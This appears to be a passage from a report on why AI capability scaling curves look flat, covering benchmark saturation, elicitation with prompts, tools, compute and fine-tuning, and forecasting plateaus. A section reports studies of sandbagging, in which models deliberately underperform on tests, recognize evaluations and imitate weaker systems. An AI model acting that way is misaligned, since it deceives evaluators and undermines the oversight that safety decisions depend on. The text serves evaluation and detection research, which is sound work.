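Wei replied that people often care about exact correctness, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that performance on several benchmarks stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that many reported sudden gains might be artifacts, not that sudden gains were impossible. Whichever side was right about a given task, the flat stretch was temporary, so people who took it as a sign that models would never learn the task were wrong.

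### From floor to ceiling in Google's hacking tests

Scores on the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set of 50 hacking challenges rose from zero to nearly the maximum within a few model generations. An early model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved none of them, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 2.0 Flash did solve 6 of the 8 easy challenges and 4 of the 28 medium ones, so the easier levels still gave some indication of its ability. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had taken an unintended shortcut in two of its 11 successes in November 2025. Google's experts judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly and counted them.

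Google had expected the older set to become too easy and worked with the same outside partner on a harder one. The older challenges each test a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known weakness. A complete attack in the newer set might require a model to scout the target, exploit a weakness, map the network and then exploit a second weakness. Google took Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on the newer set as confirmation that the model was below Google's critical level for hacking.

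A score of zero leaves a lot of uncertainty about how far a model is from completing an attack. If a model fails a four-stage attack 200 times, the most attempts Google allowed, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.5%. If the attempts are independent and the stages equally hard, that means passing each stage 35% of the time. After only 10 failed attempts, Google's minimum, the model could be passing each stage as much as 71% of the time. A model near these upper limits might need only a modest improvement to start completing attacks.

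Counting a challenge as solved after one success also makes the score reach its ceiling sooner than necessary. A challenge that a model solves once in 200 attempts counts the same as one it solves every time. Even after a model has solved all 12 hard challenges, its success rate per attempt could still rise a lot.

Later results are harder to match to either set. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, but the model card does not give the number of challenges it solved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cover the next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. Its reported score is 12 out of 12. The older set has 12 hard challenges and the newer one has 13, but the matching total doesn't establish that the challenges are the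 same as those in the older set.

If the 12 are the older hard challenges, Argon solved one more than Gemini 3 Pro, which was the most it could gain, and the result doesn't show whether it can carry out a complete attack. If they come from a revised version of the newer set, models went from the floor to the ceiling on complete attacks in 11 months. A perfect score doesn't imply perfect reliability in either case, since a model that solves 78% of similar challenges would still solve all 12 about one time in 20.

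A comparable change happened in mathematics. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Because of the revision, the two scores are not strictly comparable, but at face value they are more than 6 logits apart. Leading models' scores were bunched near the floor at launch and are bunched near the ceiling now, so the test could separate leading models well for only part of the 14 months in between.

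### What an evaluator should check

An average score doesn't show how many of a test's questions still distinguish between models. The evaluator should count the questions that every model gets right and those that every model gets wrong, because neither kind reveals a difference. If all the models solve 150 of 200 questions and none of them solves another 30, the comparison depends entirely on the remaining 20.

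Experts should then recheck the questions the strongest models miss. If a model scores 90% and half of its apparent mistakes are faults in the answer key or the automated tests, the real ceiling is around 95%. A sample of the questions it gets right is worth checking too, in case it has learned wrong answers from leaked test data.

A positive control checks the range directly. The evaluator gives the test to two systems known to differ in the skill and sees whether it separates them. If nobody knows which model is stronger, the evaluator can create a difference by giving one copy of a model less time or fewer tools. The two systems should be close in ability to the models under study and differ by about the smallest amount that would matter, because a test that separates a novice from an expert may still be useless for comparing two experts.

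If scores bunch at either end, evaluators should add easier or harder questions and report each level separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts hacking tasks into four difficulty levels. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% to 50%, a range in which scores respond strongly to ability, and the harder levels can still register improvement in later models. For long tasks, evaluators should also record the success rate per attempt and the number of stages completed. It is best to choose these measures before seeing the results, because someone who tries enough scoring rules will probably find one that makes the curve rise.

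When a harder test replaces a saturated one, evaluators should run several models on both, and at least some of the models should score in the middle of each. Google ran Gemini 3 Pro on both sets of hacking challenges, but its score was near the top of one and at the bottom of the other. Neither set measures the range of ability between them well, so a model could improve throughout that range with almost no change in either score. Challenges with two or three stages would help fill the gap.

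## Checking whether the models showed all they can do

A test with plenty of range can still miss an improvement if the testers don't get the models' best performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the skill itself. In a translation test, asking the model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so a test score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do. The main exceptions are scores inflated by leaked questions, lucky guesses or help that real users would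 not have.

Poor elicitation flattens a curve when it lowers larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores. Suppose a small model could solve 40% of a test's questions and a large one 70%, and the questions only the large model could solve need long answers. If a length limit cuts off 5% of the small model's solutions and 40% of the large model's, they score 38% and 42%, and the difference shrinks from 30 points to 4. Refusals can have the same effect. A model that could solve 70% of the questions but refuses a random 30% of them scores 49%, about the same as a model that can solve half and refuses none.

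*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 1.5% on a shape-recognition task where random guessing would score 6.2%. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much weaker model overall, scored 41.5%. Kazemi and colleagues found that most below-chance scores came from long solutions that broke down before reaching a final answer.

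### Prompting

The best-known example of a prompt changing scaling curves comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. Suzgun and colleagues selected them in 2022 from BIG-bench, which had 204 tasks from 450 contributors according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The models had been answering directly, so Suzgun and colleagues tried showing them three worked examples with the reasoning written out, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. On some tasks, scores that had stayed flat as models grew now rose with size.

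*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported a similar pattern. The method helped most when the problems took several steps, the model was large and the scaling curve was fairly flat. The largest gain was for Google's PaLM 540B, which has 540 billion parameters, on a set of multi-step mathematics problems. The model gained little on problems with one or two steps, where it already scored at least 90%. The flat curves therefore did not show an ability that mainly the large models had.

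The worked examples do not seem to have taught the models how to solve the problems. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model, with examples whose reasoning was nonsensical but still ended in the right answer. Averaged over the 23 tasks, Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that the examples mainly got the model to write out intermediate steps, although the study covered only one model.

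BIG-Bench Hard is now too easy for leading models. Kazemi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the best scores were above 90% and that developers had stopped including the benchmark in their model reports. Guessing also earns a fairly high score, because 8 of the 23 tasks offer only two possible answers. Kazemi and colleagues' replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, has a harder version of each task, and the best model scored 44.8% at its launch in February 2025. *ReSyn* (2026) found many smaller models still near chance on the new benchmark. The original benchmark produced flat curves at first because models answered without working through the problem, and later because they got nearly everything right.

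### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold is the software that runs a model's commands, returns the results and determines whether the model should continue. Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of tools matters by giving ten models 496 search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks under two conditions. In one, each model had only the tools designed for the kind of task it was doing. In the other, it had to choose from a combined library of tools for every kind of task.

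Every model's average score fell with the combined library, by 7% to 31% of its original value. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 48.4 to 45.0. The gap between them shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1, so a study that used only the combined library could easily have reported that the two models were about equally capable.

Extra tools did help on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a difficult web-search test rose from 16.2 to 23.1 with the combined library. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to tools intended for other kinds of task. In one example, an agent queried a database of AI models directly instead of repeatedly searching the web for the same information. Testers who want each model's best performance therefore need to try both a narrow and a broad set of tools.

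### Inference compute

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from budgets far above the usual ones. The main experiment covered three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted every task ten times with the same scaffold. When a run grew long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so that it could continue. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct or how many points it had earned.

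The table compares the typical published budget for each benchmark with the extended one. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest. The last column converts each gain to a common rate.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
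| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37%, so its average gain looks nearly flat. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would have added about 9 points. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since a gain of 11.7 points on 12 problems is less than one and a half problems. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they did not. A user with an expert question usually has no answer key, so the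 lower figure is more realistic for most purposes.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having leveled off if, at the largest token budget, it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench. The study also used earlier data from hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on a simulated 32-step network attack at 100 million. The other two leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after making little progress through the attack and Mythos Preview after completing most of it.

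Newer models often made better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. On the hacking challenges, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget. A small fixed budget would therefore have hidden part of the progress between generations, and a small enough one could have made the curve look flat.

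### Why HealthBench leveled off

Scores on HealthBench were flat in two ways. All six models leveled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, and newer models did no better than older ones. At the largest budget, the newer model scored higher in only 8 of the 15 possible pairs, compared with 14 of 15 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

In HealthBench, models write replies to medical conversations, and a smaller model grades them against criteria written by physicians. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that scores may have stopped rising because the models lack knowledge that more thinking would not supply, because the grader can't detect further improvement, or because the scaffold doesn't suit the task. They think extra compute helps most when a model can search, revise, use tools or check its own work. HealthBench provides no tools, but scores kept rising on Humanity's Last Exam,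 which doesn't provide them either, so a lack of tools can't be the whole explanation.

Almost all of the extended budget also went unused. The testers ended a run if a model gave three equivalent answers in a row, and at least 99.5% of HealthBench runs ended that way. This shows that the models stopped giving new answers after a few attempts, but not what they could have achieved by working through 10 million tokens.

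Spending the tokens differently did raise scores. The share of replies that passed a middling mark was 14 percentage points higher for models' best submissions than for their first, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions. Most of these retries happened within the first 16,000 tokens, so they hardly affect the gain in the table. Splitting the same total budget across ten independent attempts raised the share that passed from 50% to 78%. Both results count the best attempt, which a real user would have to identify. Models sometimes replaced a good reply with a worse one, so scoring only the last submission lowered HealthBench results more than those on the other benchmarks.

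This choice helps explain why Li and colleagues were less optimistic about long runs. They made agents keep working up to a set budget, and accuracy often leveled off or fell, as some tasks went from solved to unsolved. McFadyen and colleagues count the best submission so far, so their curves can't fall. Counting the best attempt is usually more appropriate for a danger such as hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked, while the final answer matters more for medical advice.

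How testers divide the compute can also change the slope. On all five main benchmarks, older models tended to gain more than newer ones from ten short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models scored lower with ten short attempts than with one long run. A study that used many short attempts would therefore make the generations look more alike than one that spent the same number of tokens on single long runs.

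### Fine-tuning and hidden skills

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, can bring out skills that prompting does not. To measure how well it does this, researchers need a model whose hidden skill they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such "password-locked" models by training a capable model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, aiming to match the model's score with it.

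On coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations brought performance close to the target, and one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the skill. Using 512 was not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on the available demonstrations never reached the target.

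The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model provided them, the locked model ended up better than that weaker model but often well below its own hidden ability. This is a problem at the top of a scaling curve, where there may be no stronger model, and sometimes no human expert, to provide good demonstrations. Testers could then underestimate the largest models most, which would flatten the measured curve.

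Testers who can recognize good answers but not produce them can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes (persuasion researchers have done something similar with a model that scores replies). Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding skill, but it worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and rarely produced a correct solution to reward. If a model never succeeds at a dangerous task during training, there is no success to reward, so reinforcement learning can't bring out the skill even if the model has it.

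These models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide a skill for other reasons. In a small-scale experiment, models that had hidden a skill from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned to hide it afterward.

Results from a later benchmark of elicitation methods, *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), also favored fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills in that benchmark, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed signal to a model's internal activity, failed.

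Le and colleagues showed that a different version of steering can work. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates its honest answers from its suppressed ones, then set the activity along that direction to its value for honest answers. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden skill in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, matching fine-tuning. On three of Hofstätter and colleagues' models, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models that had also gone through circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts their internal activity whenever they would otherwise show the skill.

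In the password experiments, the honest activity came from running the model with the password. The results therefore show that the skill was still there and easy to switch on, but a tester without the password would need another way to get honest answers. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, also relied on comparing honest and suppressed answers. They used the comparison to choose a small share of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to switch off. In all four models they tested, this recovered more of the suppressed skill than switching off randomly chosen heads, but the size of the gain varied.

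### Deliberate underperformance

If larger models were better at recognizing tests and had a reason to hold back, they could deliberately score about the same as their predecessors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that leading models can tell when they are being tested and can imitate weaker systems' performance. This shows that the models have some of the abilities they would need to hold back, but not that holding back caused any particular flat result.

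Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had one team train five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. A second team tried to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity. After the rules changed to allow fine-tuning, it classified two correctly.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. But ordinary models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in two cases, so a large gain doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Still, if fine-tuning raises the largest model's score by 20 points and the smallest's by 2, the original scaling curve was misleading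 whether or not the largest model was underperforming deliberately.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. One underperforming model gained about 35 points on a hacking test from one demonstration, but only 13 when given its password. Most models reached nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe after seeing one winning game, because they could repeat its moves against an opponent that always played the same way. Testers should therefore check the fine-tuned model on problems that its demonstrations don't solve.

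Training on a different task is not a reliable substitute. It worked on the model that underperformed across many tests, but it barely improved hacking performance in the model that held back only on hacking. Evaluators therefore need good demonstrations of the skill they are worried about. Taylor and colleagues caution that both underperforming models in the main game came from the same base model, and that a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist fine-tuning more. So fine-tuning on the task under test makes deliberate underperformance a less likely explanation for a flat curve but does not rule it out.

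### When to stop

A reasonable procedure starts by giving every model the same number of tries at finding good prompts and tools, then choosing the best setup on practice questions. Choosing it on the test questions inflates the score. If ten equally good prompts each have an independent error of 3 points, the one that scores best will appear about 4.6 points better than it is.

They can then raise the token budget in steps until the gains level off for every model. The final comparison should use the largest budget that any model needed, because a budget that is enough for the older models may be too small for the newest one. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which shows whether the gap between models grows with the budget.

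Their threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points from the last doubling, can serve as a stopping rule if there are enough runs. FrontierMath had only 60 runs per model in each feedback condition. A single new success would add 1.7 points, so a curve counts as level only if the last doubling brings no new successes. Even if the doubling really added 1 point, there would be about a 55% chance of seeing no new successes. Testers would need about 300 independent runs without a new success to be 95% confident that the gain was below 1 point.

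When results level off with one method, another may still improve them. On HealthBench, using more tokens barely helped, but making independent attempts did help. A method can also show no effect at first and then work when pushed further. When Le and colleagues gradually moved one model's internal activity from its suppressed value toward its honest one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose sharply. Before stopping, testers should therefore try a substantially different method, and they should include fine-tuning if they have access to the model's weights. They can also check their methods by hiding a known skill in a copy of the model and measuring how much of it the methods recover.

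Equal effort has to include the testers' time. If they spend three weeks adapting a scaffold to last year's model and then run this year's model on it unchanged, the curve will be too flat even if both models get the same number of tokens. A useful report would give the prompts and tools tried, the token budget, the number of attempts, any feedback or fine-tuning, and the hours spent on each model. Many published results omit much of this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, model reports, blog posts and leaderboards that used the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, and 28 didn't state how many answers a model could submit. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on elicitation for hacking and for manipulation.

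Someone can always imagine a better testing method, so if that were enough to dismiss a flat result, no test could support a claim that a model lacks an ability. The usual reply is that testers informing a safety decision need only make as much effort as a realistic user could. Google DeepMind's target of matching a motivated bad actor follows this logic. Someone using a model through a website might write clever prompts and try repeatedly, while someone who can download the model can also fine-tune it and remove its refusals.

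This reply makes the problem manageable, but it sets a higher standard than many evaluations meet. For the simulated network attack, McFadyen and colleagues list an earlier evaluation that allowed up to 100 million tokens, with a cost cap of about $80. Individuals can afford that, so a test that stops at 1 million tokens because larger budgets seem extravagant does not match what a realistic attacker could spend. Users also have much longer to experiment than testers do, and they share what works. So testers who want their result to hold after a model is released need to allow for better methods than the ones they tried.

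## Judging whether a plateau is real and how long it will last

A plateau is the leading explanation for a flat result if the confidence interval rules out a rise large enough to matter, the test can separate models known to differ in ability, and better elicitation helps neither the small models nor the large ones. The case becomes much stronger if someone can identify what is holding scores down and correctly predict what will change them. For example, a researcher might predict that scores will jump at every model size once the prompt includes a missing document. If the scores do jump, the researcher has explained the plateau and found a way to end it.

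### What could hold scores level

Some scores depend on another person as well as on the model. If a seller won't go below $80, even a very skilled model can't get a lower price. Similarly, listeners in a persuasion test may change their views only so far in one conversation, and if a small model already moves them that far, a larger one can't score higher. To check whether the listeners are the limit, researchers can give them the strongest messages that human experts can produce. If those messages work better than the models' messages, the listeners were not the limit. If they work equally well, the experts and the models may just be equally good, so researchers should also test topics on which people hold weaker opinions. If the listeners set the limit, every model's score should rise by a similar amount on those topics.

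A second possibility is that the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" for a task as

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of it the prompt removes. If four diagnoses are equally likely and a patient's notes rule out two, the notes remove one of the two bits of uncertainty, so $R^*$ is 0.5. The best possible model would be right half the time, and only more information, such as a blood test, could improve on that.

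The ceiling, $R^*$, is a share of information and usually differs from the best possible score. Suppose the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are evenly split, and each prompt makes one answer 90% likely. $R^*$ is then 0.53, although the best model would be right 90% of the time.

Majumdar divides the gap below perfect reliability into a resolvable part, which extra context can close because the missing information exists somewhere, and a subjective part, which remains because the question has no settled answer. A researcher can test for a resolvable gap by adding the missing information and seeing whether scores rise. To estimate the subjective gap, the researcher can give several experts all the relevant information and measure how often they agree. If two experts agree on 70% of yes-or-no cases, and all the cases are equally contentious, a model that always gave the majority view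 would match a single expert about 82% of the time. A plateau near 82% would then be unsurprising, but one at 60% would need another explanation.

Majumdar grouped benchmarks by type, applied Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, and offers the results as evidence that ceilings differ between tasks. The leading scores bunched well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks and near it on the saturated mathematics benchmarks. This fits the theory, but a strict grader or a weakness that all the models share could produce the same pattern on writing tasks. Majumdar notes that the ceiling cannot be observed directly.

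The theory also holds that scaling leaves the resolvable gap unchanged, because the model has only the prompt to work from. That seems too strong for factual questions, since a larger model can learn facts in training that the prompt leaves out. Majumdar makes a similar suggestion about question-answering benchmarks, where more capable models seem to cope better with missing context. A gap in the prompt is therefore not enough to explain a flat curve on factual questions.

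A model may also lack a skill because its training doesn't reward that skill. Zhang and colleagues found that base models scored close to the best post-trained results on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction-following. Learning to predict text had apparently given the models most of the knowledge they could use but much less of the other two skills.

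Training models of several sizes on the task can help show whether a flat curve reflects poor elicitation or a lack of ability. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, a few demonstrations were often enough to bring out a hidden skill, so if scores rise after a few examples, poor elicitation is the more likely explanation for the original flat curve. If the rise takes many thousands of examples, the training has probably taught the models something new. In that case, their ability really was flat under the old training, but the plateau would last only until a developer trained for the skill.

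A shortage of training data can have a similar effect. Majumdar derives a scaling law in which the loss depends on whichever resource is scarcer:

$$L = \max\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},\ \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) + H(Y \mid X)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt. Only the larger of the data and parameter terms counts, so if the data term is 0.3 and the parameter term is 0.1, making the model larger achieves nothing. The more common version of the law adds the two terms, so a larger model would still help a little. Either way, a researcher who finds a flat curve against model size should check whether the larger models were also trained on more data.

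### Trends that cancel

An average can stay level while everything underneath it moves. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard:

| Training compute (FLOP) | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Success on the hard questions has doubled, which could matter a lot if those are the dangerous tasks. If both trends continue, the average will stay at 50% for a while. But if the easy scores start recovering by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute while the hard scores keep rising, the average will reach 60% at $10^{25}$ FLOP and 70% at $10^{26}$, a rise that no one could have predicted from the earlier averages.

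The obvious test is to plot the groups separately. With 100 questions in each group, a 20-point change is about three standard errors, so even a fairly small benchmark would usually reveal it. But the researcher has to sort the questions carefully. Suppose every model has an even chance of answering every question correctly, and the researcher calls a question easy if the smallest model got it right. The smallest model then scores 100% on the easy questions and 0% on the hard ones, while the next model scores about 50% on both, so chance alone produces two trends that cancel. Difficulty ratings from people, or from models outside the study, avoid this problem.

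Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found opposing trends in real data. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks where accuracy stays flat over a wide range of compute and then rises sharply. They scored each answer as $-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and ranked the questions by difficulty, using the average score of models with less compute than the point where accuracy rises sharply. On hard questions, scores fell with scale and then rose. On easy questions, they rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly canceled until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. The invented table resembles the last part of such a flat stretch.

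"Easy" here means easy for small models. One question in the easiest group asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models gave the correct answer, option A, an average probability of 44%, and gave progressively less to B, C and D. That looks more like a bias toward the first option than knowledge of history. A question in the hardest group asks which way heat doesn't flow. The small models gave the correct answer the lowest probability of the four, and one of the two options they rated most likely would have been correct without the word "doesn't".

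The sorting could account for some of the early divergence. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.56 on every question. If it becomes more confident without learning anything, putting 70% on one option and 10% on each of the others, it scores −0.09 when its guess is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. If models tend to make the same guesses, the questions they guess right end up in the easy group and the ones they guess wrong in the hard group, so the two groups' scores diverge as confidence grows. This wouldn't explain why both trends later reverse.

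Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the sharp rise. Using only models below the rise, they fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two curves, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, this method predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models missed it. On an arithmetic task, the S-curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

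Wu and Lo made these forecasts using information that a real forecaster would lack. They chose the cutoff by looking at where accuracy rose, so their data ended just before performance on the easy questions turned upward. They also chose the shapes of the curves to match the pattern they had observed, and the curve for easy questions has six adjustable coefficients, which lets it swing widely beyond the data. They tested the forecasts on only three tasks and caution that other sudden gains may not follow the pattern. Sorting questions by difficulty is still worthwhile, because a flat average seems less likely to last when the scores of the groups within it are changing than when every group is flat.

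### Why a flat stretch says little about where it ends

When every group of questions is flat, a forecaster has little to go on except the shapes that other scaling curves have taken. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves with a formula made of several power laws joined by "breaks":

$$y = a + \frac{b\,x^{-c_0}}{\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{c_i f_i}}$$

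When $y$ is an error rate and $x$ is a measure of scale, $a$ is the error that no amount of scale removes and $b$ sets the height of the curve. On a log-log plot, $c_0$ is the initial rate of improvement, which is zero for a curve that starts flat. Each break $i$ happens around scale $d_i$ and changes the rate by $c_i$, and a smaller $f_i$ makes the change sharper.

The sharpness determines how much warning a forecaster gets. The table takes a curve that is flat until a single break with $c_1 = 1$ and shows how much of the removable error remains:

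| Scale as a multiple of the break | Smooth break ($f = 1$) | Sharp break ($f = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 50% | 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |

A model at a tenth of the break's scale already makes measurably fewer errors if the break is smooth. But if the break is sharp, even a model at half the break's scale has improved by only about one part in 10,000, which no practical test would detect. Data from before a sharp break therefore look almost the same whether the break comes at twice the largest scale tested or at a thousand times that scale.

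Caballero and colleagues showed this with small models learning to add four-digit numbers, using the number of training examples as the measure of scale. The break came at about 415 examples. Even with more than 1,000 training runs at each size, they could predict the rest of the curve only if their data included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without noise, which is like having unlimited runs, they still needed data from 415 examples or more. The formula otherwise forecasts well. It predicted results at larger scales better than four older formulas did on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

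*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods fit a single best curve, and that many real curves start flat before they improve. A Bayesian forecast gives a range of possible curves instead, which represents the uncertainty better, but on a flat stretch the range depends heavily on the forecaster's prior assumptions. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a sharp break will come somewhere between $10^{22}$ and $10^{28}$ FLOP, with every tenfold step equally likely. If the curve is still flat at $10^{25}$, the chance of a break in the next tenfold step has risen from about 17% to 33%. A second forecaster initially puts the chance of no break in that range at 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the six steps. For this forecaster, the same data raise the chance of no break to 67% and put the chance of a break in the next step at only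 11%.

### Using fine-tuning to look ahead

Fine-tuning can help estimate where a plateau will end, which the flat curve alone doesn't show. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks that models start to solve only beyond a certain scale. Fine-tuning on the task made improvement begin in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data made it begin in even weaker ones. They measured how this starting point changed with less data, and used the trend to estimate where it would be without fine-tuning, when models get only a few examples in the prompt.

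They used pre-training loss as the measure of scale and modeled the score as

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $B$ is the floor score, $A$ is the rate of improvement, and $E$ is the loss at which improvement starts. They then modeled how $E$ changes with fine-tuning on $D$ examples as $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$. They fitted all the parameters together and set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

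The researchers tested the method by fitting it to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, whose prompted scores were all close to the floor, and comparing its predictions with results from 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions of where improvement starts were within 0.1 units of loss of the true point. The researchers also measured how far ahead the method could predict by leaving out the later versions of the small model. On MMLU, it worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to improve. The figure was 3.9 times less for a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 for a test of common sense and 2.3 for a test of grammar.

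Even the best of these is less than a tenfold increase in compute, so a developer whose next model will use ten times as much could still be surprised. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a 1,000-fold range of compute but covered skills that had already started to improve. The margin of 0.1 can also cover a wide range of sizes for large models. The method was tried with Meta's LLaMA 2 on a difficult coding test, where even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. It predicted that improvement would begin 0.15 units of loss further on, at about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 would correspond to roughly a threefold difference in model size. Nobody has checked the coding forecast, because Meta did not release a version of LLaMA 2 that large.

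The method is still a useful check when scores are at the floor. If models of different sizes all fail when prompted, but the larger ones do better after fine-tuning on the same data, the flat stretch will probably end. If they all fail after fine-tuning too, the method can't show whether a rise is far off or won't come at all. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Many of the most worrying tasks require agents to do this.

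### Forecasts checked against later models

Forecasters can test their methods by fitting a curve to older models and checking it against newer ones. Zhang and colleagues did this with curves meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, including the science questions and the multi-step reasoning test, the share of later models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models exceeded the curve too often. When they tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, the old curves still capped the best scores on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception.

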